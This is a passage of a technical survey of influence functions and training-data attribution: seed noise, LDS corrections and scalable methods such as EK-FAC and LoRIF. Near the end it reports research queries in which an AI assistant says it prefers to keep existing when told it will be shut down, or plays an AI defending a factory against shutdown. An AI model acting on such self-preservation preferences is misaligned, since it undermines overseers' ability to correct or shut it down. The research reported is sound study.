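With k = 30, random scores give a rate of about 30%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%, since only 20% of the labels are wrong. Pruthi and colleagues used the same count, which is taken here at a single point in the ranking. The check on whether this rate predicts accuracy after retraining is new. With averaged scores, the correlation between the rate and that accuracy was mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. With voting, it was 0.8 or 0.9 on Mistral for every method except cosine similarity. On Llama, it was only 0.5 or 0.6 for those methods, and 0.2 for cosine similarity.

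The rate is a reasonable way to eliminate poor layers before retraining, but computing it requires knowing which labels are wrong. If a dataset's errors are unknown, someone could flip some of its labels and measure the rate on those, but a layer that finds flipped labels well may be worse at finding the original errors.

### Whether influence is worth the cost

Loss, confidence and margins are computed from predictions that training already makes. Last-layer TracIn also takes fairly little compute, since it requires only predictions and features at a few checkpoints. Gradients through the whole network require a separate backward pass for each example, and influence functions also require the inverse Hessian. Voting requires a score for every pair of training and validation examples, or 2.25 million scores per layer for 4,500 training and 500 validation examples.

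Koh and Liang's spam experiment, in which self-influence beat training loss, is still the best evidence that influence finds more errors, but it used a linear model and randomly flipped labels. For image networks, simple training records are hard to beat. In Maini and colleagues' tests, average accuracy during ordinary training did about as well as second-split forgetting, which requires a second round of training. Song and colleagues' denoising algorithm needed only a loss threshold.

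Average loss or margin is therefore a sensible starting point for cleaning a whole dataset, with a person checking the flagged examples. The case for influence scores is stronger when the aim is to find errors that harm particular queries, because an example's own loss doesn't show which queries it affects. Even then, the Llama results are a reason to first compare removing the examples that influence flags with removing random ones.

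## Separating an example's effect from the randomness of training, 2021–2026

Part of any measured effect of a training example may come from the random seed used in training rather than the example. A score from one trained network is therefore a good reason to delete or relabel an example only if other networks trained on the same data would produce a similar score. Researchers began measuring the seed's share of the effect in 2021.

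### How much the scores change between runs

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) used two small tasks, telling handwritten 0s from 1s with 1,000 MNIST images and telling the letters A and B apart with about 800 images from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. They trained a small convolutional network several times, changing only the starting weights, only the order of the images or only the batch size. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image with two of the networks and compared the two sets of scores. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the two sets, with MNIST first and CoMNIST second in each cell.

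| Score | New starting weights | New data order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.037 / 0.004 | 0.046 / 0.005 | 0.116 / 0.016 |
| Influence function | 0.014 / 0.004 | 0.066 / 0.005 | 0.010 / 0.010 |
| TracIn, exact version | 0.693 / 0.650 | 0.432 / 0.497 | – |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.830 / 0.937 | 0.954 / 0.953 | 0.938 / 0.943 |
| Representer values | 0.906 / 0.897 | 0.982 / 0.934 | 0.980 / 0.904 |
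| Dot product of final gradients | 0.664 / 0.909 | 0.774 / 0.874 | 0.704 / 0.930 |
| Cosine similarity of final gradients | 0.867 / 0.824 | 0.956 / 0.882 | 0.951 / 0.862 |

The first row is the most worrying. Other researchers had judged every other method against leave-one-out effects, which come from actual retraining, yet the effects measured with one set of starting weights barely correlated with those measured with another. On CoMNIST, the top tenths of the two rankings shared only 12% of their images, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The networks classified at least 95% of the test images correctly, so removing one training image probably changed very little, and most of what Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured was noise.

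Influence functions were just as unstable. The networks were small enough to invert the Hessian exactly, so the solver wasn't the cause. Small changes in the damping also changed the scores a lot.

Most of the correlations in the last four rows are above 0.8, so Karthikeyan and Søgaard overstate the problem there when they describe all the methods as extremely sensitive. Still, people usually look only at the top of a ranking, and two checkpoint-based TracIn rankings from different starting weights shared only 56% of their top tenth on MNIST and 63% on CoMNIST.

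The exact version of TracIn assigns credit at each training step, so its scores depend heavily on data order. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that two identical examples will almost certainly get different scores, because the network trains on them at different steps, even though their expected scores are equal. The checkpoint version gives both copies the same score.

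### Averaging over many networks

Karthikeyan and Søgaard propose averaging each score over many networks with different starting weights and data orders. To test this, they trained two separate sets of 20 networks and compared the two sets' average scores. For checkpoint-based TracIn, the correlation rose from 0.75 between single networks to 0.94 between averages on MNIST, and from 0.93 to 0.99 on CoMNIST. The correlation for leave-one-out effects rose only from 0.05 to 0.13 on MNIST and stayed near zero on CoMNIST, while the correlation for influence functions stayed near zero on both datasets.

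They conclude that leave-one-out effects are a poor standard for neural networks. But 20 runs may simply be too few. If scores from two single runs have a correlation of r, and the noise in different runs is independent, then

correlation between averages over k runs ≈ k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging 20 runs gives 0.83 when r = 0.2, but only 0.02 when r = 0.001. In the second case, reaching 0.5 takes about 1,000 runs. The leave-one-out effect could therefore have a stable average that 20 runs are too few to detect.

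A stable score can still be wrong. A score that ignored the network, for example, would never change between runs. Karthikeyan and Søgaard therefore added a test in which they knew the cause of the output. They put a small mark on some training images of one class and labeled them as the other, so the network learned to mislabel marked test images. On MNIST, every averaged score identified the marked training images as the influential ones. On CoMNIST, only cosine similarity and the two versions of TracIn did. Representer values failed there, although they had been among the most stable scores. The test is fairly easy because many training images share one conspicuous pattern, so passing it is little evidence that a score can find the effect of a single ordinary example.

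### Training as a draw from a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the randomness as part of what attribution should explain. In their account, a training set doesn't determine a network but a probability distribution over networks, and each run draws one network from it. Removing an example changes the distribution. They call the size of the change the example's distributional influence, and it can take several forms:

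mean influence = average output with z − average output without z

variance influence = variance of the output without z − variance with z

Wasserstein influence = distance between the two whole distributions

For a single output, the Wasserstein distance is easy to estimate from equal numbers of runs with and without z. The estimate is the root mean square difference between the two lists of outputs, sorted and paired in order. If four runs with z give 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and four runs without it give 0, 1, 3 and 4, both averages are 2.0, so the mean influence is zero. But removing z raises the variance from 0.005 to 2.5, and the Wasserstein distance is 1.5. The output of any one run is much less predictable without z, which the averages alone don't show.

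Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a case like this in an artificial regression task with one input. Removing the training point x₃₀ shifted the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing x₃₁ shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs, and x₃₁ was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance.

They also used influence functions to search MNIST for training images whose removal would change the variance of an output but hardly change its average. Retraining a fully connected network without those images changed the output's distribution as predicted. Such a search could help make the results of repeated training runs more consistent. Both demonstrations are small, and they don't show how often examples in a large dataset affect the variance much more than the average.

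One can estimate the new distribution without retraining by training several networks on all the data, using unrolled differentiation to estimate how removing z would have changed each one, and comparing the adjusted outputs with the original ones. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried this by removing a fixed group of examples from a dataset about concrete strength. The predicted outputs were closer to those of retrained networks than the original outputs were, in both average and Wasserstein distance.

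In this framework, the LDS tests mean influence, because it averages outputs over seeds before ranking the subsets. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest versions of the LDS for the other kinds of influence, and in their preliminary results these rank training examples differently.

### Measuring single removals with 2,550 runs

Low correlations with leave-one-out retraining had been the main evidence against influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is valid but noisy. An attribution method can predict how removing an example changes the distribution of trained networks, but not which network a particular run will produce. Detecting the effect of a single removal takes many runs, as Feldman and Zhang's calculation had already implied. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common attribution methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well.

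Training with the same seeds with and without an example reduces the number of runs needed to measure its effect. Suppose removing the example changes the average loss on a query by 0.01, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. With 200 unpaired runs of each kind, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.01, as large as the effect itself. If the losses of two runs with the same seed have a correlation of 0.9, most of the noise cancels in the difference, and 20 pairs give the same standard error.

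Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with GPT-2 small, comparing their method, *LoRIF*, with an earlier one called LoGRA. LoRIF stores compressed gradients so that influence functions can handle large datasets.

1. They fixed a training set of 1,024 text sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 487 other passages as queries.
2. Before computing any scores, they picked 50 training sequences at random.
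3. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen sequences. This makes 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs.
4. For each query and each removed sequence, they averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds. They averaged the influence scores over the 50 models trained on everything.
5. For each query, they computed the Spearman correlation between the scores and the measured changes for the 50 removals, then averaged over the queries.

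Models with the same seed had the same starting weights and minibatches. When a sequence was left out, its minibatch had seven sequences instead of eight, so the later minibatches did not change. Li and colleagues also switched off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training.

The average correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). These correlations are moderate, but the removed sequences were chosen at random, and most of them presumably have small effects. For random removals on MNIST, Bae and colleagues had found correlations of at most 0.12 with retraining from the original starting weights. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the new result makes it hard to argue that influence functions are unrelated to leave-one-out effects in neural networks.

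The confidence intervals are too narrow for a general claim. They come from resampling the queries while keeping the same 50 removed sequences, so they omit the uncertainty from choosing those 50. The reported correlations also use all 50 seeds, so they can't show how much of the agreement comes from averaging. Conditions were also favourable, since the training set was tiny, which gives each sequence more weight, and the runs lasted only 384 steps at a low learning rate.

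### Influence functions as the limit of unrolling

Koh and Liang derived the influence function for a loss with a single minimum that training always reaches. If the result of training is random, the formula needs a different justification. Mlodozeniec and colleagues provide one by working out what unrolled differentiation gives after a very long training run.

In the recursion given earlier, d is the difference in weights that leaving out z would cause. A minibatch of B examples drawn at random from n contains z with probability B/n, so z adds (learning rate / n) × g(z) to d in an average step. On average, d therefore stops changing when H × d = g(z)/n, or

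d = (1/n) H⁻¹ g(z)

This is the change in weights that the influence function estimates. In a network with one weight, a curvature of 4, a gradient of −2 for z and 100 training examples, d settles at −0.005. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves d 40% of the remaining way to that value.

In a real run, the curvature and gradients change as the weights move, and each minibatch adds noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that d still approaches the influence function if the run converges to a local minimum, each minibatch is an independent random draw, and six conditions hold:

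1. The Hessian and the gradient of z's loss are bounded and change smoothly with the weights.
2. The learning rates shrink fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite, but slowly enough for their own sum to be infinite. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this condition.
3. The weights and d stay bounded throughout training.
4. At a minimum, the gradient of z has no component in directions where the training loss is completely flat.
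5. Curvatures at the minima are either zero or at least some fixed distance above zero.
6. Near the minima, training with infinitely small steps would converge quickly and along a path of limited length.

The fourth condition matters because each step preserves all of the old d in flat directions, where the curvature is zero, so a gradient in such a direction would add to d forever. Even when the condition holds, d can keep a component in flat directions from earlier in the run, which the inverse Hessian can't capture because here it ignores those directions. If a run settles at a saddle point instead of a minimum, d generally grows without limit.

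The proof doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss or a single minimum, which makes it much more relevant to neural networks than the original derivation. But it describes training that never ends. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so the learning rates have a finite sum, and the parameters may still be far from their limit in directions with very little curvature. SOURCE was designed to handle this problem.

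On the Concrete dataset, the correlation between the predictions of unrolled differentiation and those of influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The gradients of the queried outputs had only a tiny component in flat directions, so the part that influence functions miss made little difference. The experiment did not compare either estimate with retraining, which may end in a different minimum.

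A second theorem doesn't depend on the path training takes. It assumes that training draws weights from a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a set of weights falls exponentially as its loss rises. As this distribution concentrates on the lowest loss, the influence function becomes the best small shift for turning networks trained with z into networks trained with slightly less weight on z. SGD only resembles a procedure that produces such a distribution, so this is a weaker argument for applying the formula to ordinary training.

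### Correcting the LDS for noise

Noise affects the LDS too, even though it compares random halves of the training set instead of single removals. A network's measured output on a query is the average output for its training subset plus noise from the seed. Vary and colleagues write λ for the ratio of two variances:

λ = variance of the output between seeds / variance of the average output between subsets

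If λ is 1, changing the seed alters the output as much as changing half of the data does. The noise is unrelated to the attribution method's predictions, so it doesn't affect their covariance with the outputs. But it adds to the variance of the outputs, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations. With R seeds per subset, averaging divides the noise variance by R:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

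Charles Spearman described this effect of measurement error in 1904. Training on more subsets makes the observed correlation more precise, but it is still too low.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for each query and took the median. The table also shows how a true correlation of 0.50 would appear with different numbers of seeds.

| Data and network | Median λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
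|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

CIFAR-10 probably has much more noise because each ResNet-9 started from new random weights, whereas every BERT and GPT-2 run started from the same pretrained model.

The formula can also be used to correct the observed correlation for noise. With at least two seeds per subset, we can estimate the noise variance from the differences between seeds and subtract it. Suppose that outputs averaged over two seeds have a variance of 2.7 between subsets, and single runs on the same subset have a variance of 3.4. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 1.7, so the true variance between subsets is 2.7 − 1.7 = 1.0. An observed correlation of 0.30 is then corrected to 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0), or 0.49.

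On CIFAR-10, applying this correction with two seeds removed much of the error that remained after averaging 20 seeds without it. A researcher who wants the usual uncorrected five-seed score, to compare with earlier work, can also estimate it from two seeds. Doing so took between a fifth and a half as many training runs for the same accuracy.

The derivation applies to Pearson correlation, while the LDS uses rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert one into the other with a formula that is exact if predictions and outputs have a joint normal distribution. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of models, the average difference between the two correlations was at most about 0.02, and the formula predicted it to within 0.006. The fit was worst for WikiText-2, where the outputs were clearly not normally distributed. The correction also has a safety limit for very noisy data,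 which leaves some bias when λ/R is above 3.

Using few subsets also biases the rank correlation. For normally distributed data, a true rank correlation of 0.50 is underestimated by about 0.04 on average with 10 subsets, but by less than 0.005 with 100. An adjustment published by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948 removes this bias. With the adjustment, 32 subsets gave as accurate an LDS for TRAK on CIFAR-10 as 96 subsets did without it.

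The attribution scores are also noisy, as Karthikeyan and Søgaard had found, because they depend on the particular network that produced them. Averaging scores over several networks reduces this noise and improves the predictions, whereas correcting for seed noise only improves the measurement of their quality. Vary and colleagues use a similar formula to forecast the gain from averaging. From the scores of two networks, they could usually predict the LDS of a much larger group to within 0.008, but the single-model version of TRAK was so noisy on CIFAR-10 that they needed five networks.

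### What this means for older low scores

Park and colleagues used five seeds when they introduced the LDS. With the median λ for CIFAR-10, using five seeds lowers the measured correlation by nearly a quarter, and using one lowers it by more than half. Methods tested on the same retrained networks should mostly keep their ranking, because the noise lowers all their scores by similar proportions. Comparisons between papers that used different numbers of seeds are much less reliable. A method that scored 0.24 with one seed may be as good as another that scored 0.39 with five.

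Training randomness obscures the effect of removing a single example far more than the effect of removing a random half of the training set. If the effects of examples add up, the variance of the average output is n/4 times as large between random halves of a training set of n examples as between removals of one random example. For CIFAR-10, n/4 is 12,500, so a λ of 3.43 for halves corresponds to about 43,000 for single removals. With one new seed per run, a true correlation of 0.50 would then appear as 0.002, so a leave-one-out correlation near zero is not evidence against an attribution method. In the GPT-2 test, 50 seeds could be enough to detect a signal because n/4 is only 256 for its 1,024 sequences and pairing the seeds cancelled part of the noise.

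This calculation doesn't show that noise caused all the earlier failures of influence functions. Basu and colleagues mostly continued training from existing weights and removed the examples with the largest estimated influence, so their noise was smaller and their effects were larger than the calculation assumes. Nobody has measured how much of the decline they found between small networks and ResNet50 came from noise. Correcting for noise also can't turn a true correlation of zero into a positive one.

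Noise also can't explain much of the shortfall on language data. With five seeds on WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC influence functions averaged over ten models. Correcting for noise raises this only to about 0.48. Most of the remaining gap from 1 must come from the estimates themselves, including their assumption that the effects of examples are additive.

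## Computing influence for models with billions of parameters, 2022–2026

GPT-2 is small enough for researchers to retrain it hundreds of times and compare the results with attribution scores. For a model with a billion weights, even calculating the scores is difficult. The Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, which would take four million terabytes to store at four bytes each. LiSSA avoids storing the Hessian, but it may need thousands of Hessian-vector products and must be rerun for every query.

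The other obstacle is that each training example needs its own gradient. A gradient with a billion entries takes up 4 GB, so storing the gradients of a million examples would take 4,000 TB. Recomputing the gradients for each query avoids storing them but requires another pass through the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining.

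### Keeping the directions of greatest curvature

In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2022), Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues replace the Hessian with the loss's curvature along a few directions, which they find by Arnoldi iteration, a method from 1951.

1. Pick a random vector with one entry per weight.
2. Multiply it by the Hessian, using a Hessian-vector product on 512 training examples. Remove any part that points along the earlier vectors and scale the rest to length 1.
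3. Repeat step 2 with the new vector until there are about 200 vectors.
4. Record how the Hessian acts on these vectors in a table of about 200 by 200. The table's eigenvalues approximate the largest curvatures of the full Hessian.
5. Keep the 10 to 100 directions with the largest curvatures.
6. For a training example and a query, find how far each gradient extends along each direction. Multiply the two lengths, divide by the curvature and add up the results.

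Suppose the two directions kept have curvatures of 50 and 20. If the training gradient has components of 10 and 4 along them and the query gradient has components of 5 and 5, the sum is 10 × 5/50 + 4 × 5/20 = 2. Steps 1 to 5 run only once per model. Step 6 can calculate a gradient's components along the kept directions directly, without storing the full gradient.

The first five steps take time proportional to the number of weights. For a vision transformer with 300 million weights, they took 15 hours on a four-core TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors. Storing the 200 vectors would take 800 GB for a model with a billion weights.

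The method discards flat directions, even though the inverse Hessian gives them the most weight. Schioppa and colleagues argue that training gradients lie mostly along directions of high curvature, and that small curvatures are hard to use because dividing by them magnifies any error. If the true curvature is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, that direction gets twice the weight it should. On a network with 3,000 weights, small enough to compute the exact Hessian, Arnoldi iteration with enough directions was better at finding wrong labels than the exact Hessian.

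Their other results are mixed. They used self-influence to look for mislabeled images in MNIST, with a network of 800,000 weights. LiSSA took 4,900 seconds to score the images and reached an AUC of 0.989. Arnoldi iteration with 100 directions took 353 seconds to set up and 1.9 seconds to score the images, and reached 0.982. But randomly compressed gradients, used without curvature, reached 0.986, and TracIn with ten checkpoints reached 0.997.

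Curvature was more useful for machine translation. When Schioppa and colleagues paired some German sentences with the wrong English ones, Arnoldi iteration detected them with an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.852 for random compression to the same size. They then scored 100 million sentence pairs from the web, at 2.2 million an hour, and trained a new model on the tenth with the lowest self-influence. Its BLEU score (a measure of agreement with reference translations) was 30.8, compared with 17.8 for training on all the pairs and 28.6 for training on a tenth chosen by random compression. This is good evidence that the scores help to clean data, but the researchers didn't compare predicted and actual effects on individual queries.

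### Factoring the curvature of each layer

EK-FAC keeps every direction but assumes that the curvature has a simple structure. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one weight is the activity of its input multiplied by the slope of the loss at its output. EK-FAC can therefore describe the layer's curvature with two much smaller tables.

1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring any curvature that links weights in different layers.
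2. Run training text through the model. At each position, draw a next token (a word or part of a word) from the model's own predictions and compute the slopes for it.
3. Average the products of every pair of inputs in one table and the products of every pair of output slopes in another. Find the main directions (eigenvectors) of each table.
4. Combine each input direction with each output direction, and measure the average squared gradient along every combination. This is the estimated curvature in that direction.
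5. To apply the inverse Hessian to a query's gradient, express the gradient in these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus damping, and convert the result back.

An older method, K-FAC, skips step 4 and multiplies the curvatures of the two tables, as if inputs and slopes varied independently. Suppose a layer has a single weight. On half of the examples, the squared input is 1 and the squared slope is 9, and on the other half the values are swapped. The average squared gradient, which step 4 measures directly, is 9, but the product of the two averages is 5 × 5 = 25.

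A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores 1 million numbers for the inputs, 16 million for the outputs and 4 million curvatures, or about five times the number of weights. Once these are computed, a new query needs only a few matrix multiplications instead of thousands of LiSSA steps. However, EK-FAC doesn't reduce the number of training gradients, and computing them takes most of the time when there are many examples.

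### Projecting gradients at random

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues published along with the LDS, makes the gradients themselves smaller.

1. Train several networks on random parts of the training set.
2. Treat each network as linear near its final weights, so that the gradient of its output on an example serves as a list of features for that example.
3. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix to shorten it to, say, 4,096 numbers.
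4. Apply the influence formula for logistic regression to the shortened gradients. The curvature matrix is now only 4,096 by 4,096 and easy to invert.
5. Average over the networks.

Randomly projecting a gradient with a billion entries down to 4,096 numbers shrinks it from 4 GB to 16 KB and preserves dot products between gradients on average. With k numbers, the typical error is about 1/√k of the product of the two gradients' lengths, or 1.6% for k = 4,096. This error is small compared with the dot product of two similar gradients, but it can exceed the dot product of two nearly orthogonal ones.

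TRAK's disadvantage is that it needs several networks. Averaging over many CIFAR-10 classifiers is practical, but few people can train a large language model even twice. Vary and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that TRAK's scores can be very noisy with a single model. Park and colleagues applied TRAK to image classifiers, to the language models BERT and mT5, and to CLIP, which matches pictures with text. They caution that its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits the network.

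The random matrix is also a problem for large models. For a billion weights and 4,096 outputs, it has four trillion entries.

### Storing gradients in compressed form

LoGRA, published in 2024, needs much smaller random matrices because it projects each layer's gradient separately, using one matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs. One layer of GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so its gradient is a table with 2.4 million entries. Reducing both dimensions by a factor of eight leaves a 96-by-384 table with 36,864 entries. The two matrices that do this have 1.25 million entries in total, whereas a single matrix that reduced the whole table to the same size would have 87 billion.

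LoGRA computes the projected gradient of each training example once and saves it for later queries. For the 232,585 training sequences that Li and colleagues used with GPT-2 small, the saved gradients took up 575 GiB, and reading them from disk accounted for 96% of query time.

LoRIF, a method by Li and colleagues, compresses the saved gradients further. Each gradient is a table of numbers, and a table can often be approximated by multiplying one column by one row. For example, the table with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6) is exactly the column (2, 3) times the row (1, 2). Storing one column and one row in place of a 96-by-384 table takes 480 numbers instead of 36,864. Adding more such products makes the approximation more accurate but takes more storage.

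A single product captured only 30–39% of a gradient's squared size in GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights. But it takes up so little space that LoRIF can start from a larger table, and Li and colleagues found that, for the same storage, a larger table improved the scores more than a closer approximation did.

Larger tables cause trouble with the curvature. If both sides of that GPT-2 layer shrink by a factor of only four, its curvature matrix takes up more than 80 GB. LoRIF therefore keeps only the r strongest directions and assumes that all the others have no curvature except the damping λ. If σ² is the curvature along a direction, the estimate is

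influence ≈ (1/λ) × [g(q) · g(z) − sum over kept directions of σ² / (λ + σ²) × (g(q) along it) × (g(z) along it)]

The subtraction removes nine tenths of the contribution from a direction with σ² = 9λ. Arnoldi iteration gives the discarded directions no weight, while LoRIF gives them the most.

The table shows results from Li and colleagues for GPT-2 small with 487 queries. They calculated the LDS from 100 random halves of the training set, with five seeds per half.

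| Method | LDS | Storage | Preparation | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 7 hours | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 6 hours | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, large | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 37 minutes | 211 seconds |
| LoGRA, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 19 minutes | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 48 minutes | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 18 minutes | 3 seconds |
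| LoGRA, small | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 minutes | 16 seconds |

EK-FAC is the most accurate and needs the least storage, but it has to recompute the training gradients for each batch of queries. That is acceptable for a single investigation but not for daily use with new queries. LoRIF's advantage is clearest in its smaller versions, which match LoGRA with about a ninth of the storage. The large version is more accurate than LoGRA's, but it takes longer to prepare and to answer queries.

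### Searching the training data of a 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four language models built at Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Before that, the largest models studied with influence functions had about 300 million weights. For each query, made up of a prompt and a completion, they estimated how much adding another copy of a training sequence would raise the log-probability of the completion. They calculated influence only through the fully connected layers, which hold most of the weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

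They couldn't compute a gradient for every training sequence, so they tried two ways of choosing candidates. The first was a text search with a slightly modified version of BM25, which gives a document more points for sharing rare words with the query. They kept the 10,000 best matches and computed influence only for those. The search takes little compute, but it can't find a passage that affects the answer without sharing words with the query. Differences between the results for two queries may also come from the search rather than the model.

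The second way was to take a large unfiltered sample and compare each training gradient with many queries at once, so that each gradient had to be computed only once. To keep hundreds of query gradients in memory, Grosse and colleagues compressed them into sums of 32 column-times-row products, with almost no change in the scores. LoRIF later applied the same idea to the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. From the distribution of scores, they estimated that for most queries, a sample of 5 million sequences would contain ten as influential as the top ten from the text search. Their sample was only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some sequences with higher scores.

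### The check against the PBRF

Retraining models of this size was infeasible, so Grosse and colleagues compared the scores with the PBRF, the local response that influence functions are thought to estimate. They began with small networks for tabular data, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, where they could compute the PBRF accurately. For each query, they measured the correlation between the scores and the PBRF over 500 random training examples. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both did better than the plain dot product of the gradients.

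Grosse and colleagues repeated the test on the 810-million-parameter model with five queries, approximating the PBRF with a large number of training steps, and got the same ordering. They didn't check the three larger models this way. They also leave open how well the PBRF captures what happens during training. The test therefore supports EK-FAC as a replacement for LiSSA, but it doesn't show that removing a sequence from the training data would have the predicted effect.

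### How influence was spread

No single training sequence accounted for a typical completion. An influence of 1 would multiply a completion's probability by about 2.7, and an influence of 0.1 would raise it by about 10%. Among eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. The completions carried much more information than influences of this size could account for, so Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned them from many sequences together.

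Influence was still spread unevenly across training sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which very large values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. The percentages are crude because they leave out negative influence. If many small scores are noise that would cancel out, counting only the positive ones makes influence look more spread out than it is.

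Influence functions do detect direct copying. For famous quotations, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the 100 most influential training sequences all contained nearly the same passage. The highest influence score for that opening was only 0.009, perhaps because the training data contains so many copies that one more makes little difference. Apart from famous passages, Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence, even when they searched for shared words.

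On average, influence was spread almost evenly over the lower, middle and upper layers of the largest model, but the distribution varied by type of query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation. Many earlier studies saved time by computing scores from the last layer alone, which would miss much of the influence in other layers.

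### Larger models and more abstract matches

The most influential sequences changed with the size of the model. In one query, an AI assistant is told that it will be shut down and replies that it would prefer to go on existing. For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning; one was about the Israeli government. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

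An arithmetic question about a girl selling clips gave a similar result. The smallest model's example was a court case about clips on a lift, while the largest model's most influential sequence solved a trigonometry problem. For simple factual questions, even the smallest model's most influential sequences often contained the answer.

Grosse and colleagues also found influence across languages. They took the ten English sequences that most influenced two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size.

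These findings suggest that larger models generalise from meaning more than from wording, but the evidence is weaker than the examples make it appear. Grosse and colleagues set aside sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these sequences often looked irrelevant, and they don't know whether such scores are errors. They also compared EK-FAC with the PBRF only in the smallest of the four models, so EK-FAC's accuracy may change with model size.

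In other queries, the assistant played a dangerous AI, for instance one planning to defend a paperclip factory against attempts to shut it down. For the largest model studied, the training sequences with the most influence on these answers were almost all articles about the risks of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues take this as support for the view that the model imitates its training data at an abstract level, and as weak evidence against sophisticated planning. All the influence scores came from pretrained models smaller than the fine-tuned assistant that wrote the answers. These scores can help explain how such an answer became possible, but not why the assistant gave it.

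### Sensitivity to word order

Grosse and colleagues noticed that in nearly all influential sequences, the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the completion. They tested this with an invented fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", using the name as the completion and everything before it as the prompt. They then wrote various training sequences and calculated the influence each would have.

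Rewording the fact made little difference to the influence as long as the name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence considerably. Deleting the part about the presidency didn't change the remaining influence, which therefore came from the name alone and not from its connection with Astrobia. Translation showed the same effect. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one training sequence had an influence of 0.116 with the English first, 0.030 with the Mandarin first, and 0.020 with only the Mandarin text.

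A possible reason is that a transformer's lower layers process the words it has already read, while its upper layers work out the next word. Training on a sentence that begins with Pfaff's name changes how the lower layers represent the name but doesn't teach the upper layers to produce it. Grosse and colleagues stress that the finding is about influence functions. A long training run might connect the two directions in ways that a local estimate can't detect.

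### Whether better curvature gives better scores

A more accurate Hessian doesn't necessarily give more accurate influence scores for neural networks, because they violate several of the influence formula's assumptions. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong (2025) tested this on a controlled classification task and found that better Hessian approximations consistently gave better influence scores. Hong also separated the steps of recent approximations to find which ones reduced accuracy the most.

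Using curvature also improved the LDS in Li and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. With gradients projected as in the large version of LoGRA, the LDS was 0.058 without curvature and 0.312 with it. In another test, they saved LoRIF's projected gradients without the column-and-row compression and changed only the number of curvature directions. Increasing that number from 4,096 to 16,384 raised the LDS from 0.353 to 0.388.

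That is nearly as high as EK-FAC's 0.394, so LoRIF seems to trail EK-FAC mostly because it compresses the gradients, rather than because the two methods estimate curvature differently. Without compression, though, the gradients took up 2,298 GiB for a model with only 124 million weights.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also improves the curvature step. Its method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC and refines the result with an iterative solver, which needs fewer steps than it would alone. The benefit of curvature is less clear for finding wrong labels, since random compression without curvature beat Arnoldi iteration, which uses it, on MNIST.

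### Sizes scored and sizes checked

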